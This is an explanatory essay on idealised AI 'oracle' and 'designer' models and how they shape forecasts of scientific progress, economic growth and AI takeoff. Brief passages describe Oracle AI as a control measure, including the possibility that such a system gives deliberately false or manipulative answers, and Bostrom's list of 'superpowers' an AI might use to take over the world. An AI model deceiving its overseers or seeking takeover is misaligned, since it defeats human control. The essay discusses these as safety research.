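# AI as a flawless oracle or designer: how realistic the models are, and what they do to forecasts

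## What is meant by an AI oracle and an AI designer?

An AI oracle and an AI designer are two simplified models of what a very advanced artificial intelligence could do. Suppose a doctor asks a machine for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. An oracle gives her a true answer, which may be a treatment that stops the disease or may be that no treatment can. A designer gives her the recipe for a drug that cures the patients who take it. Many forecasts of AI's effects on science, the economy or military power assume one of these machines, often without naming it.

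In the oracle model, AI is a system that correctly answers any question. In the designer model, it is a system that produces a working design for any physically possible technology. The two overlap, since a doctor could use an oracle as a designer by asking it for the formula of a drug. But a designer only has to produce a design that works, not a true account of why it works. Aspirin, for example, was on sale for about seventy years before pharmacologists found out how it acts. Someone also still has to build the technology from the design.

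### Four assumptions

Each model packs together four assumptions. A machine could meet some of them and fail the rest, so it pays to take them apart.

- There are no errors. Every answer is true, and every design works the first time anybody builds it.
- No question is out of range. The doctor can ask about Alzheimer's disease, an unproved theorem or the next election, and an answer comes back each time.
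- Cost and delay are negligible. She has her cure the same afternoon and can afford to ask a million further questions.
- The machine needs no new observations. What people have already recorded is enough, and nobody has to collect more tissue samples, run an animal study or recruit patients for a trial.

A system can meet some of the four assumptions without meeting the others. A fortune-teller answers any question at once and without looking anything up, but the answers are unreliable. A pocket calculator is fast, almost never wrong and needs no experiments, but its range is tiny. A good university hospital, given a century, might well find the true cause of Alzheimer's disease, but at great expense and after thousands of experiments. When a forecast relies on an all-capable machine, it is useful to ask which of the four assumptions its result needs.

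Philosophers of science call an assumption of this kind an idealisation, which is a deliberate falsehood used to simplify a model or find a limit. Physics students leave out friction for the same reasons. A modeller can set an AI's error rate to zero without believing that it will be zero. Problems arise when a forecast uses a number from the simplified model without accounting for the AI's errors.

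### From Laplace to Drexler

In his *Essay on probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and that can analyse all these data. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace treated this intelligence as a limit, and wrote that the human mind will always stay "infinitely removed" from it. He took probability to depend partly on our knowledge and partly on our ignorance, and the intelligence is the limiting case with no ignorance. He also assumed that it already has every observation it needs. A computer that has read every medical journal does not, and in chaotic systems, where small errors of measurement grow exponentially, even very good data would not let it predict far ahead.

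Laplace's intelligence only predicts, whereas the machines in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) can design other machines. Good, a British mathematician, expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces his central argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell us how to control it.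 Many quotations omit this condition, but the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

Good's claim is weaker than the designer model, because his machine only has to beat people at design, which it could do even if many of its designs failed. His premises also don't settle whether the next machine takes a week or ten years to build. He did estimate that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but he was wrong.

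Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and much of their argument is about how long it lasts. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the risks of advanced AI, describes a gradual takeoff in which some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after they reach the human average. In a moderate takeoff, AI passes from below human level to above it relatively quickly. Other writers have imagined a takeoff that takes days or hours.

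In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that brought nanotechnology to a wide public, the American engineer Eric Drexler estimated how fast an AI designer could work. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, so he estimated that an electronic device with the structure of a brain would think about a million times faster than a person. He concluded that it could do a year of design work in about ten seconds, since an engineer who works eight hours a day for a year puts in about 10.5 million seconds. In an hour it would do the work of centuries. He predicted that many fields would soon advance to the limits of natural law and stop there. He called such a system a "genie machine" if it was also put in charge of energy, materials and molecular machinery and taught to understand what people ask for, which is almost the complete designer model.

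The ten seconds cover only thinking. Engineers also run experiments, but Drexler argued that these would slow the machines down less than one might expect. His reasons depend on another invention, the assembler, a molecular machine that builds objects to exact specifications from individual molecules. Engineers now test a new alloy because nobody can predict how it will crack after ten million bends. If every part came out exactly as specified, calculation could replace most such tests. Assemblers would also build small apparatus in minutes and make it easy to run a million experiments at once. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler. A forecaster who adopts Drexler's speed without his assemblers leaves out the reason he gave for it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of such devices, quotes Drexler's warning that even assemblers "will not be able to build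 everything that could exist".

### Kelly's objection

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, criticized the assumption that a clever enough machine needs no new observations. His essay *Thinkism*, on his website The Technium, quotes a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's idle computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It emails orders for the proteins to commercial laboratories, and they arrive in two days and assemble themselves into a device that builds more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

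"Thinkism" is Kevin Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He argued that nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading the whole scientific literature and thinking about it, because the data needed to identify the right hypothesis do not exist yet. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments produce the missing data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks. Simulation only partly avoids this delay. A simulated cell can run at any speed, but somebody has to check it against a real cell, at the real cell's pace.

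One item in the scenario has proved more realistic than Kelly's tone suggests. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, earned its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, which supports his point about the need for data, but it also shows how far computation can go once the data exist. His argument that readers can relax because thinkism does not work is weaker. He accepts that a super AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and a machine that has to wait for its experiments could still change a great deal in ten years.

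### Oracles as a safety measure

The word "oracle" also has a different, technical meaning in AI safety. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. They worried that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future, and examined whether confining it to answers would make it easier to control. They concluded that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous".

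That definition restricts what the machine can do but doesn't specify how often it is right. A system that gave false answers, even on purpose, would still be an Oracle AI, and the possibility of manipulative answers is one reason control remains hard. The oracle model, by contrast, assumes 100% accuracy and doesn't specify the machine's goals.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the oracle with three other types of system. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, long-range aims in the world without waiting for orders. A tool is software that its makers have not built to pursue goals. Bostrom drew up this list, too, to compare how people might keep control. The designer idea appears elsewhere in the book, in a list of "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group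 guide to the book, lists technology research as one of six, along with hacking, strategy, social manipulation, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. Bostrom meant these as advantages over other agents nearby. An AI with the technology superpower would invent better weapons than its rivals, but some of its prototypes might still fail, and neither work forecast a machine that is never wrong.

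### Amodei's country of geniuses

The best-known recent version of this picture comes from Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Amodei is a former biology researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at ten to a hundred times human speed. He summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used the image again in a January 2026 essay, where he called such AI possibly the most serious threat to national security in a century and, as Fortune (2026) reported, said it could be as little as one to two years away.

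The image of AI as geniuses leaves out two of the four assumptions, because geniuses make mistakes and these ones run experiments. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* contrasts the AI with a genie, since nothing in the essay implies that it would simply know the recipe for a room-temperature superconductor or a cure for cancer. It would have to search for them. Amodei rejected both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the reverse view, that data and social obstacles limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little.

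To find a middle position, he proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster a goal can be reached when more intelligence is applied to it and all else stays equal. His analogy is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little. The planes are then a bottleneck, or weak link, which is a task or input that limits the whole result however good everything else is. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with six spent working out what to make and four spent on trials. Instant thinking would cut the total to four years, and a machine a thousand times cleverer could not shorten it further unless it also changed the trials.

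Amodei listed five factors that limit what intelligence can do. First, processes in the outside world take time: cells need time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between the many theories. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than present computers do. Fourth, people impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Fifth, physical laws set hard limits, for instance on the energy that computation needs.

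Most of these limits loosen with time. An AI could help build the bigger accelerator, or find a way to learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals. It could also shorten trials by designing better drugs. Amodei points out that the average cancer drug adds only a few months of survival, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit, whereas regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months because they worked so well. He expects physical laws to remain fixed and the other limits to weaken gradually without disappearing completely.

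His estimate for biology was that the next 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. He reckoned that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He was open to as much as 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the average speeds are similar. He doubted that anyone could skip the first rounds of experiments, each of which takes a certain time no matter how many others run at the same time.

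He calls the tenfold figure a guess, and he heads a company that sells AI. Still, the CRISPR case is a fair reply to Kelly, because the main thing missing there was an idea. How much the two men disagree depends on how many such ideas are already in published research but unnoticed, and neither offers a way to count them.

A critic in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, made the opposite objection, that Amodei's essay pictures top human experts running a hundred times faster and gives no argument that AI would stop at their level instead of becoming radically smarter. Amodei had written in a footnote that AI would probably help build better AI, but that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit the effect. This answers only part of the objection. Greater intelligence cannot make a mouse age faster, but a smarter AI might choose experiments so well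 that three rounds yield as much as thirty, and how far that can go is an open question.

Economists define explosive growth as growth of world output above 30% a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in a little over two and a half years. At the roughly 3% of recent decades, doubling takes more than twenty. Whether a country of geniuses could cause explosive growth depends on how much the remaining bottlenecks limit growth, which economists describe with a formula.

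## What do economic models predict if AI becomes infinitely capable?

Economists can model an infinitely capable machine by setting its productivity to infinity. The predicted gain is usually finite and often small. In one calculation, unlimited free software makes the economy about 2% richer. In another, infinitely productive research machines make science a little more than twice as fast. In other models, growth explodes. The outcome depends mostly on whether people still do some of the work.

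All these models treat production as a collection of tasks and average over them, so their predictions depend heavily on the type of average they use. If a woman drives the first half of a journey at 50 km/h and a teleporter carries her the rest of the way instantly, her average speed is 100 km/h. A better teleporter can't raise it, because driving already accounts for all of the travel time. This average is the harmonic mean of 50 and infinity, whereas their arithmetic mean would be infinite.

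Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Petrol from two filling stations has a very high elasticity, while left shoes and right shoes have an elasticity of zero. Below 1, every task is essential, and infinite output at some tasks still leaves a finite total because the other tasks limit it. At 1 or above, infinite output at a single task makes the total infinite. The journey corresponds to an elasticity of one half.

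### Research with infinitely productive machines

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, set out to calculate the marginal returns to intelligence that Amodei had asked about. Jones, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, starts from an outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival with a certain heart disease. He calls it Z and writes its rate of improvement as

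dZ/dt = ζ · Z^φ · [ ∫ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ below 0.

Here r(j) is the amount of work done on task j, and tasks are indexed from 0 to 1. The square bracket with its outer exponent is the average over tasks. ζ is a constant, and φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as it accumulates.

Three quantities then determine what AI can do for the field. The automation share, γ, is the fraction of research tasks that machines perform. Machine productivity, M, is how well they perform those tasks on average. The third, θ, sets the strength of the bottlenecks by controlling how performance is averaged across tasks. The average is arithmetic when θ is 1 and harmonic when θ is −1, and as θ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-performed task counts. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 gives the elasticity of one half in the car journey example. "Machines"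 includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, and a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more work per dollar than a researcher.

Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones assigns the other third to machines. He then assumes that machines become infinitely productive at every task they already do, and that the laboratory divides its fixed budget optimally among tasks. With the substitution parameter θ at −1, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast.

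When θ is −1, the cost of a unit of progress is the square of a sum, and each task adds the square root of its own unit cost to that sum. Machine tasks make up a third of the sum and human tasks two thirds, the same as their shares of spending. Infinitely productive machines cost nothing per unit of work, so their third of the sum falls to zero. The sum drops to 2/3 of its original value and the cost of progress to 4/9, so the same budget buys 9/4 times as much progress.

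Most of that gain comes well before machines become infinitely productive. By the same formula, machines ten times as productive as today's would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, and machines a hundred times as productive would speed it up by a factor of 2.0. A laboratory that already had machines a hundred times as productive would gain only another 10% from infinitely productive ones.

A third is also a high estimate of AI's share, because spending other than wages includes buildings, electricity, telescopes and particle accelerators. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, a sixth of the sum disappears instead of a third, and progress becomes 1.44 times as fast.

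The limits so far assume that people keep all their present research tasks. The limit rises quickly if AI takes over some of them. If AI takes over 25% of these tasks and all machines are infinitely productive, progress can be at most 4 times as fast. If it takes over 90%, the limit is 225 times. The table shows results for finitely productive machines, calculated from Jones's formula and his assumption that machines do half of all research tasks at the start.

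| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Speed of progress if machines become 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Machines that are ten times better than today's and can do every task speed up research 22.5 times. Infinitely good machines that leave half of the human tasks to people speed it up only 9 times. Doing every task adequately can therefore speed up research far more than doing some tasks perfectly, but only if the machines are much cheaper than people for the same work. Jones's starting figures imply that machines are already four times as cost-effective as researchers at the tasks they do. If machines of that quality could do every task, progress would be 2.25 times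 faster, the same gain as from perfecting machines at the tasks they already do. If AI could do all the remaining work but only at the cost of a researcher's wage, progress would not speed up at all.

Jones sets the threshold for "transformative" AI at a tenfold acceleration, since the industrial revolution raised growth roughly ten- to twentyfold. With θ at −1, no amount of machine intelligence is enough to reach that threshold until AI does about half of today's human research tasks. Amodei's millions of geniuses would fall short if more than half of those tasks could not be done on a computer. A superintelligence might therefore multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up a large share of the work.

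These multiples describe the initial jump in speed. Later gains may be smaller if the easier discoveries come first, and Jones cites evidence that this happens both in economic growth and in the shrinking of computer chips. He also warns that bottlenecks can occur across industries as well as across tasks within a laboratory. Making battery research ten times faster does little for overall growth if research on housing and health care continues at its old pace.

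He still expects modest accelerations to matter. At 2.6% annual growth instead of 1.8%, living standards would rise about fiftyfold in 150 years.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

These results are very sensitive to θ. With the same third of spending on machines, infinite productivity speeds up progress 3.4 times if θ is −1/2, but only 1.5 times if progress depends entirely on the weakest task. As θ approaches zero, the speedup no longer has a limit. A forecaster can get a large effect from AI by changing θ slightly, so the evidence for θ's value deserves a closer look.

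Benjamin Jones relies mainly on a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted a formula of the same form to hundreds of scientific and technological fields to see how output changed with the inputs. The estimated θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. However, the inputs that varied were people, as Jones notes in a footnote. He argues that the same principles apply to machines.

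That may be so, but it extrapolates far beyond the data. Studies of research teams show how much a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. The model requires an estimate of how much a machine makes up for slow human work when the machine improves a thousandfold, and no team has members who differ by that much. Researchers might also reorganise their work around a very cheap input in ways they never would around one brilliant colleague. Jones proposes experiments that would vary the inputs on AI benchmarks task by task, which would measure how much AI makes up for slow human work.

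His other evidence involves machines. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute, but economists' progress in understanding the economy has not sped up by anything like that factor. Telescopes and microscopes have improved on the human eye by similarly huge margins. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, made one step of drug design radically faster without making finished drugs available much sooner. The harmonic mean is exact in computer science, where Amdahl's law gives the speed of a program as the weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts.

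These examples are strong evidence that research has bottlenecks, but weaker evidence for a value of exactly −1. Each example also involves a machine that does one narrow task.

### Why infinite software is worth 2%

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti asked a similar question about the whole economy. In their model, too, people or machines can perform each task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. They call the bottlenecks "weak links".

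They first consider a simple extreme. Suppose that some group of tasks, which now accounts for a share s of GDP, becomes infinitely productive overnight while everything else stays as it is. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the American economy. With an elasticity of one half, the exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. Charles Jones said in his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (May 2026) that infinite software would make us just 2% richer. The paper's March edition uses a lower baseline elasticity of 0.3, which reduces the gain to about 0.9%.

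The formula differs from Benjamin Jones's only because Jones and Tonetti keep all other inputs fixed, while his laboratory spends the money saved on free machine work on the tasks that remain. When the elasticity is one half, Jones and Tonetti get 1/(1 − s) and Benjamin Jones gets (1 − s)^−2. For a third of the budget, that is 1.5 against 2.25. In his model, the budget for the remaining tasks grows from two thirds of the total to the whole of it, which multiplies the result by a further 1.5. At any elasticity below 1, moving the money multiplies the result by a further 1/(1 − s).

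Each assumption fits a different case. A laboratory can hire more technicians at the going wage, but a whole economy cannot hire from outside itself. An economy could still reassign the people whose work the machines had taken over, whereas the simple calculation assumes they stay idle. This simplification matters little for software but much more for larger changes.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of AI doing half of all paid work, roughly a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At an elasticity of 0.3, their formula gives a gain of about 19% (the paper prints 18%). If every displaced office worker moved to one of the remaining jobs and did it as well as the people already there, the labour on those jobs would double, and with capital unchanged the formula would give about 48%. Retraining on that scale would take years and might not work, but 19% is at the low end of the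 model's range.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar figure from Charles Jones's latest essay. In the essay's scenario, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The blogger, who is managing editor of the journal that published the essay, adds that a change of this size would take decades.

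The two kinds of result also measure different things. Benjamin Jones's 2.25 is a multiplier on the speed of research, so its benefits accumulate year after year. The 2% for software is a one-time rise in the level of income, after which growth continues as before. In this simple form, neither calculation includes the possibility that better software helps engineers invent better robots.

### Growth that accelerates slowly

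The second half of Jones and Tonetti's paper adds that feedback. Automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research makes machines good enough to take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti based the numbers on American history since 1950. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster over that period than people did at theirs.

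They also reran history with one change. After 1950, firms keep improving their machines but never give them a new task. In this version, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 disappears. However fast computers became, most of their benefit would have been lost if they had only done the work that machines did in 1950. This supports the lesson of the table above with actual data, since past growth came largely from machines spreading to more tasks.

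The data on automation are weak, as the paper acknowledges. No statistical office records what fraction of tasks machines perform, so the paper relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones had been automated. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated lead of machines over people shrinks from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. The January edition carried a warning that its numbers were likely to change for this reason.

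The forecasts have changed from edition to edition. In the slower of two scenarios, where AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income in 2060 was 19% above its old trend in the January edition and 13% above it in the March edition. The paths in Charles Jones's May talk are slightly higher than in March, with annual growth rising from 2% to 3% over several decades.

In the faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. In the March edition, growth approaches 10% in 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, describes a later edition that uses a lower elasticity (0.2 instead of 0.3) and has growth reaching 13% by 2040. The rising path Jones showed in May also includes 13%. That rate would be astonishing by historical standards. It is well below the 30% that economists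 call explosive, but growth can keep rising after it reaches 13%.

What happens after that depends on who does the last few tasks. The paper models three endings: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slower scenario, all three look the same for about 75 years. In the faster one, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

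Weak links can severely limit output if some tasks always require people. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, infinite productivity at 95% of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the other 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year. Their examples include helping a confused patient with dementia through the night and rewiring a renovated building.

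The case for an elasticity well below 1 rests partly on studies of capital and labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. It also draws on the share of American business income that goes to computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. If machines could easily replace everything else, that share would have risen as computing got cheaper. Charles Jones (2026) similarly notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive.

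### When intelligence saturates or costs more

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu reached a related result in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They split the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. Physical work changes the world, and intelligence makes people better at choosing how to change it. Because the two sectors complement each other, the returns to more intelligence saturate, however fast AI grows.

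Suppose, for example, that the intelligence and physical sectors have equal weight, the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, and output starts at 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and infinite intelligence raises it to 2. An architect who can draw a perfect house in a second still needs builders, and eventually better drawings no longer lead to more houses. Doubling the physical sector would double the ceiling on output, so AI could raise that ceiling by designing better construction robots.

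Kording and Marinescu focused mainly on wages. In their model, people move into physical work as AI takes over intellectual tasks. In their baseline simulation, wages first rise because the whole economy produces more, then fall as automation goes further.

Other economists have dropped the assumption that answers take no effort. In *Genius on Demand* (2025), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish two types of knowledge worker. Routine workers apply existing knowledge, with some uncertainty. Geniuses create new knowledge, and they need more effort to answer a question the further it is from what is already known. An AI genius could extrapolate easily from a well-studied protein to a close relative, but might need a huge effort for a protein unlike any on record.

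In the model, when geniuses are scarce, they work mostly on questions near the edge of a field rather than those midway between two known answers. Once AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses move to the questions farthest from known answers, where their advantage over AI is greatest. AI may eventually replace routine workers entirely if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses.

The AI in this model can be too expensive to use, but it makes no errors. Only the routine workers' answers are uncertain, and a harder question raises the price of a genius's answer without making it less reliable. The model therefore drops one of the oracle model's four assumptions, negligible cost, and keeps another, the absence of errors. This is reasonable in a model of who does which job, but it leaves out the case where a customer pays a low price for a confident wrong answer to a question that was too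 hard for the AI.

### When machines do every task

Aghion, Jones and Jones studied how automating the production of both goods and ideas would affect growth. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, bottlenecks may restrain growth as long as automation is partial, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both, so that no task needs a person. The two Joneses in the first study, Benjamin and Charles, are also the economists best known for stressing bottlenecks.

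Firms can build more machines but not more people. As long as production needs workers, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, because there are fewer workers per machine. Once machines can do everything, doubling their number doubles output. The economy can then invest the extra output in more machines without running short of workers.

However, replacing all workers does not by itself push growth above 30%. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the economy invests a fifth of its output, 5% of its capital wears out each year, and capital is worth two and a half years of output. If machines replaced all workers and output became proportional to capital, growth would settle at 3%. To reach 30% at the same rate of investment, capital would have to produce output equal to its own value in about seven months instead of two and a half years. If the economy invested half of its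 output, about seventeen months would be enough. Models that predict explosive growth reach such rates because research keeps making machines more productive, and under full automation machines also do the research.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They found three forces that could raise growth about tenfold: AI workers that an economy can multiply like any other capital, a rapid increase in their number, and a burst of output if automation happens quickly. They considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible with AI that can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is not yet justified.

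In these models, AI can set off explosive growth without being an oracle. It can make mistakes, run experiments and take its time, provided that it can do every job, including physical work, at a low enough cost. No existing machine has that range. The models also often leave out inputs that nobody can manufacture. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. A forecast of "infinite income" in 2060 is a sign that an equation has left out some limit.

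### What the optimists reply

Many people who expect much faster growth accept the mathematics but dispute the inputs. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) observes that a growth economist ten years ago would have recognized the basic parts of Jones and Tonetti's model, and he lists several things the model leaves out.

One objection to the model is that inventors choose what to work on. The model assumes that a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together, but in reality inventors can earn the most by removing bottlenecks. If everything else in house-building became nearly free, anyone who could automate the wiring would make a fortune. This is a good objection, and it suggests that the last human tasks might be automated sooner than past averages imply. Still, a large reward does not guarantee a solution. Drug companies have wanted shorter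 clinical trials for decades, but most trials are still held up by waiting for patients.

The model also cannot represent AI that improves AI, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. And it leaves out AI that makes a worker better at a bottleneck task without replacing her. For example, a nurse with an excellent AI diagnostic assistant might care for twice as many patients, which would ease the bottleneck even though a human still does the task.

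Coey's most basic doubt is about the use of historical data. Jones and Tonetti's data go back at least to the 1980s, and some series stop in 2017. Most machines in those decades did only one kind of task. A welding robot could not also do a firm's accounts, so a low elasticity may reflect the machines of the period as much as any permanent feature of production. Coey also suggests that AI might make it easier to find and combine earlier discoveries, which would change the rate at which research produces ideas, but he has no new estimates. He concedes that suggesting extensions is vastly easier than building a model with them.

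Bayesian Investor goes further and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. This is only partly right, because another input would then be scarce (the post names energy), and the elasticity would still determine how much that scarcity limits growth. But an economy can build power stations much faster than people can get better at their jobs, so growth would no longer be limited by human workers, who improve by half a percent a year.

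The argument therefore depends on how soon robots can do general physical work. Bayesian Investor expects this around the end of the decade and estimates that Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. His main evidence is that the length of computer tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly, and he claims that this trend will carry over to physical tasks. Two robotics papers give that claim some support, but it remains the least certain step. It is also easy to check, because if he is right, robots will be rewiring renovated buildings more cheaply than electricians can by about 2030, at least where growth depends on that work.

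## How do takeoff forecasts use an AI that designs?

Forecasts of a fast takeoff usually assume that AI first designs better AI, and that the better AI then designs everything else, from medicines to spacecraft. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, separates these two steps in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It considers the first step quite plausible, or at least knows of no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent it, but thinks forecasters have barely examined the second.

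The first step in these forecasts is automating AI research, which avoids many of the weak links in economists' growth models. A company that wants better AI has to automate only this one kind of work, and nearly all of it happens on computers.

### The software feedback loop

AI improves when companies use more computing power ("compute") and when they develop better software, which here includes training methods, training data and the programs that let a model use tools. More compute requires more chips, and chip factories take years to build, but better software runs on the chips a company already has.

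*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* examines what happens if AI takes over all AI research and development. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A "software intelligence explosion" is runaway progress that comes from software alone. Forethought argues that soon after full automation, companies could run hundreds of times as many automated researchers as there are leading human ones today, or more.

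From then on, better software means more research. If a new method halves the compute that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner, unless improvements have become too much harder to find. The outcome depends on the return to research, which is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort put into it doubles. Each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before if the return is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

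The table shows how much the outcome depends on this number, assuming that machines do all the research, software twice as good supplies twice as much research, and the first doubling takes a year.

| Return to research | Time for the second doubling | Time for software to become about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
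| 1.2 | 0.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.7 years | 3.3 years |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates this process in more detail. It assumes that half of recent AI progress came from compute and half from software, then holds compute constant, so progress loses one of its two sources at the start. Research needs cognitive labour and compute for experiments, and the labour grows in proportion to software quality. The simulation also has to limit how good software can get, since no program can do useful work without computation.

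This simulation includes no human help because it starts when AI has automated all AI research. Errors are not a separate input, and they may matter less than one would expect. If half of the AI researchers' projects fail and the AI notices each failure, the company has half as many effective researchers. Every doubling then takes twice as long, but with a return above 1, each is still shorter than the last. Failures are more serious if people have to find them, because the number of human checkers doesn't double when the software does, so checking would become a bottleneck. For the first step, it is therefore much more important that bad designs are caught, either by the AI itself or by automatic tests that take few resources to run, than that the AI never produces any.

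### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The best-known story about this loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds five AI agents, each of which helps build the next. In late 2025, Agent-1 is great at helping with AI research. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at this research than any person, and 300,000 copies of it think roughly fifty times as fast as people. Agent-5 follows in 2028 and far surpasses human geniuses in every field.

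The AI 2027 scenario acknowledges errors at first, describing the agents of mid-2025 as stumbling, but about six months later they are good enough to speed up research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, objected to this jump in his 2025 essay *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He pointed to the industry's history of late deliveries and saw no mechanism in the story that would remove the errors. He expected agents to inherit hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) from the language models inside them.

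He also questioned how Agent-2 gets smarter. In the scenario, copies of it produce training data day and night. That works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate problems and check the answers. But nobody knows how to check invented data about the effects of a 30% tariff on the world economy, or about a drone war between India and Pakistan.

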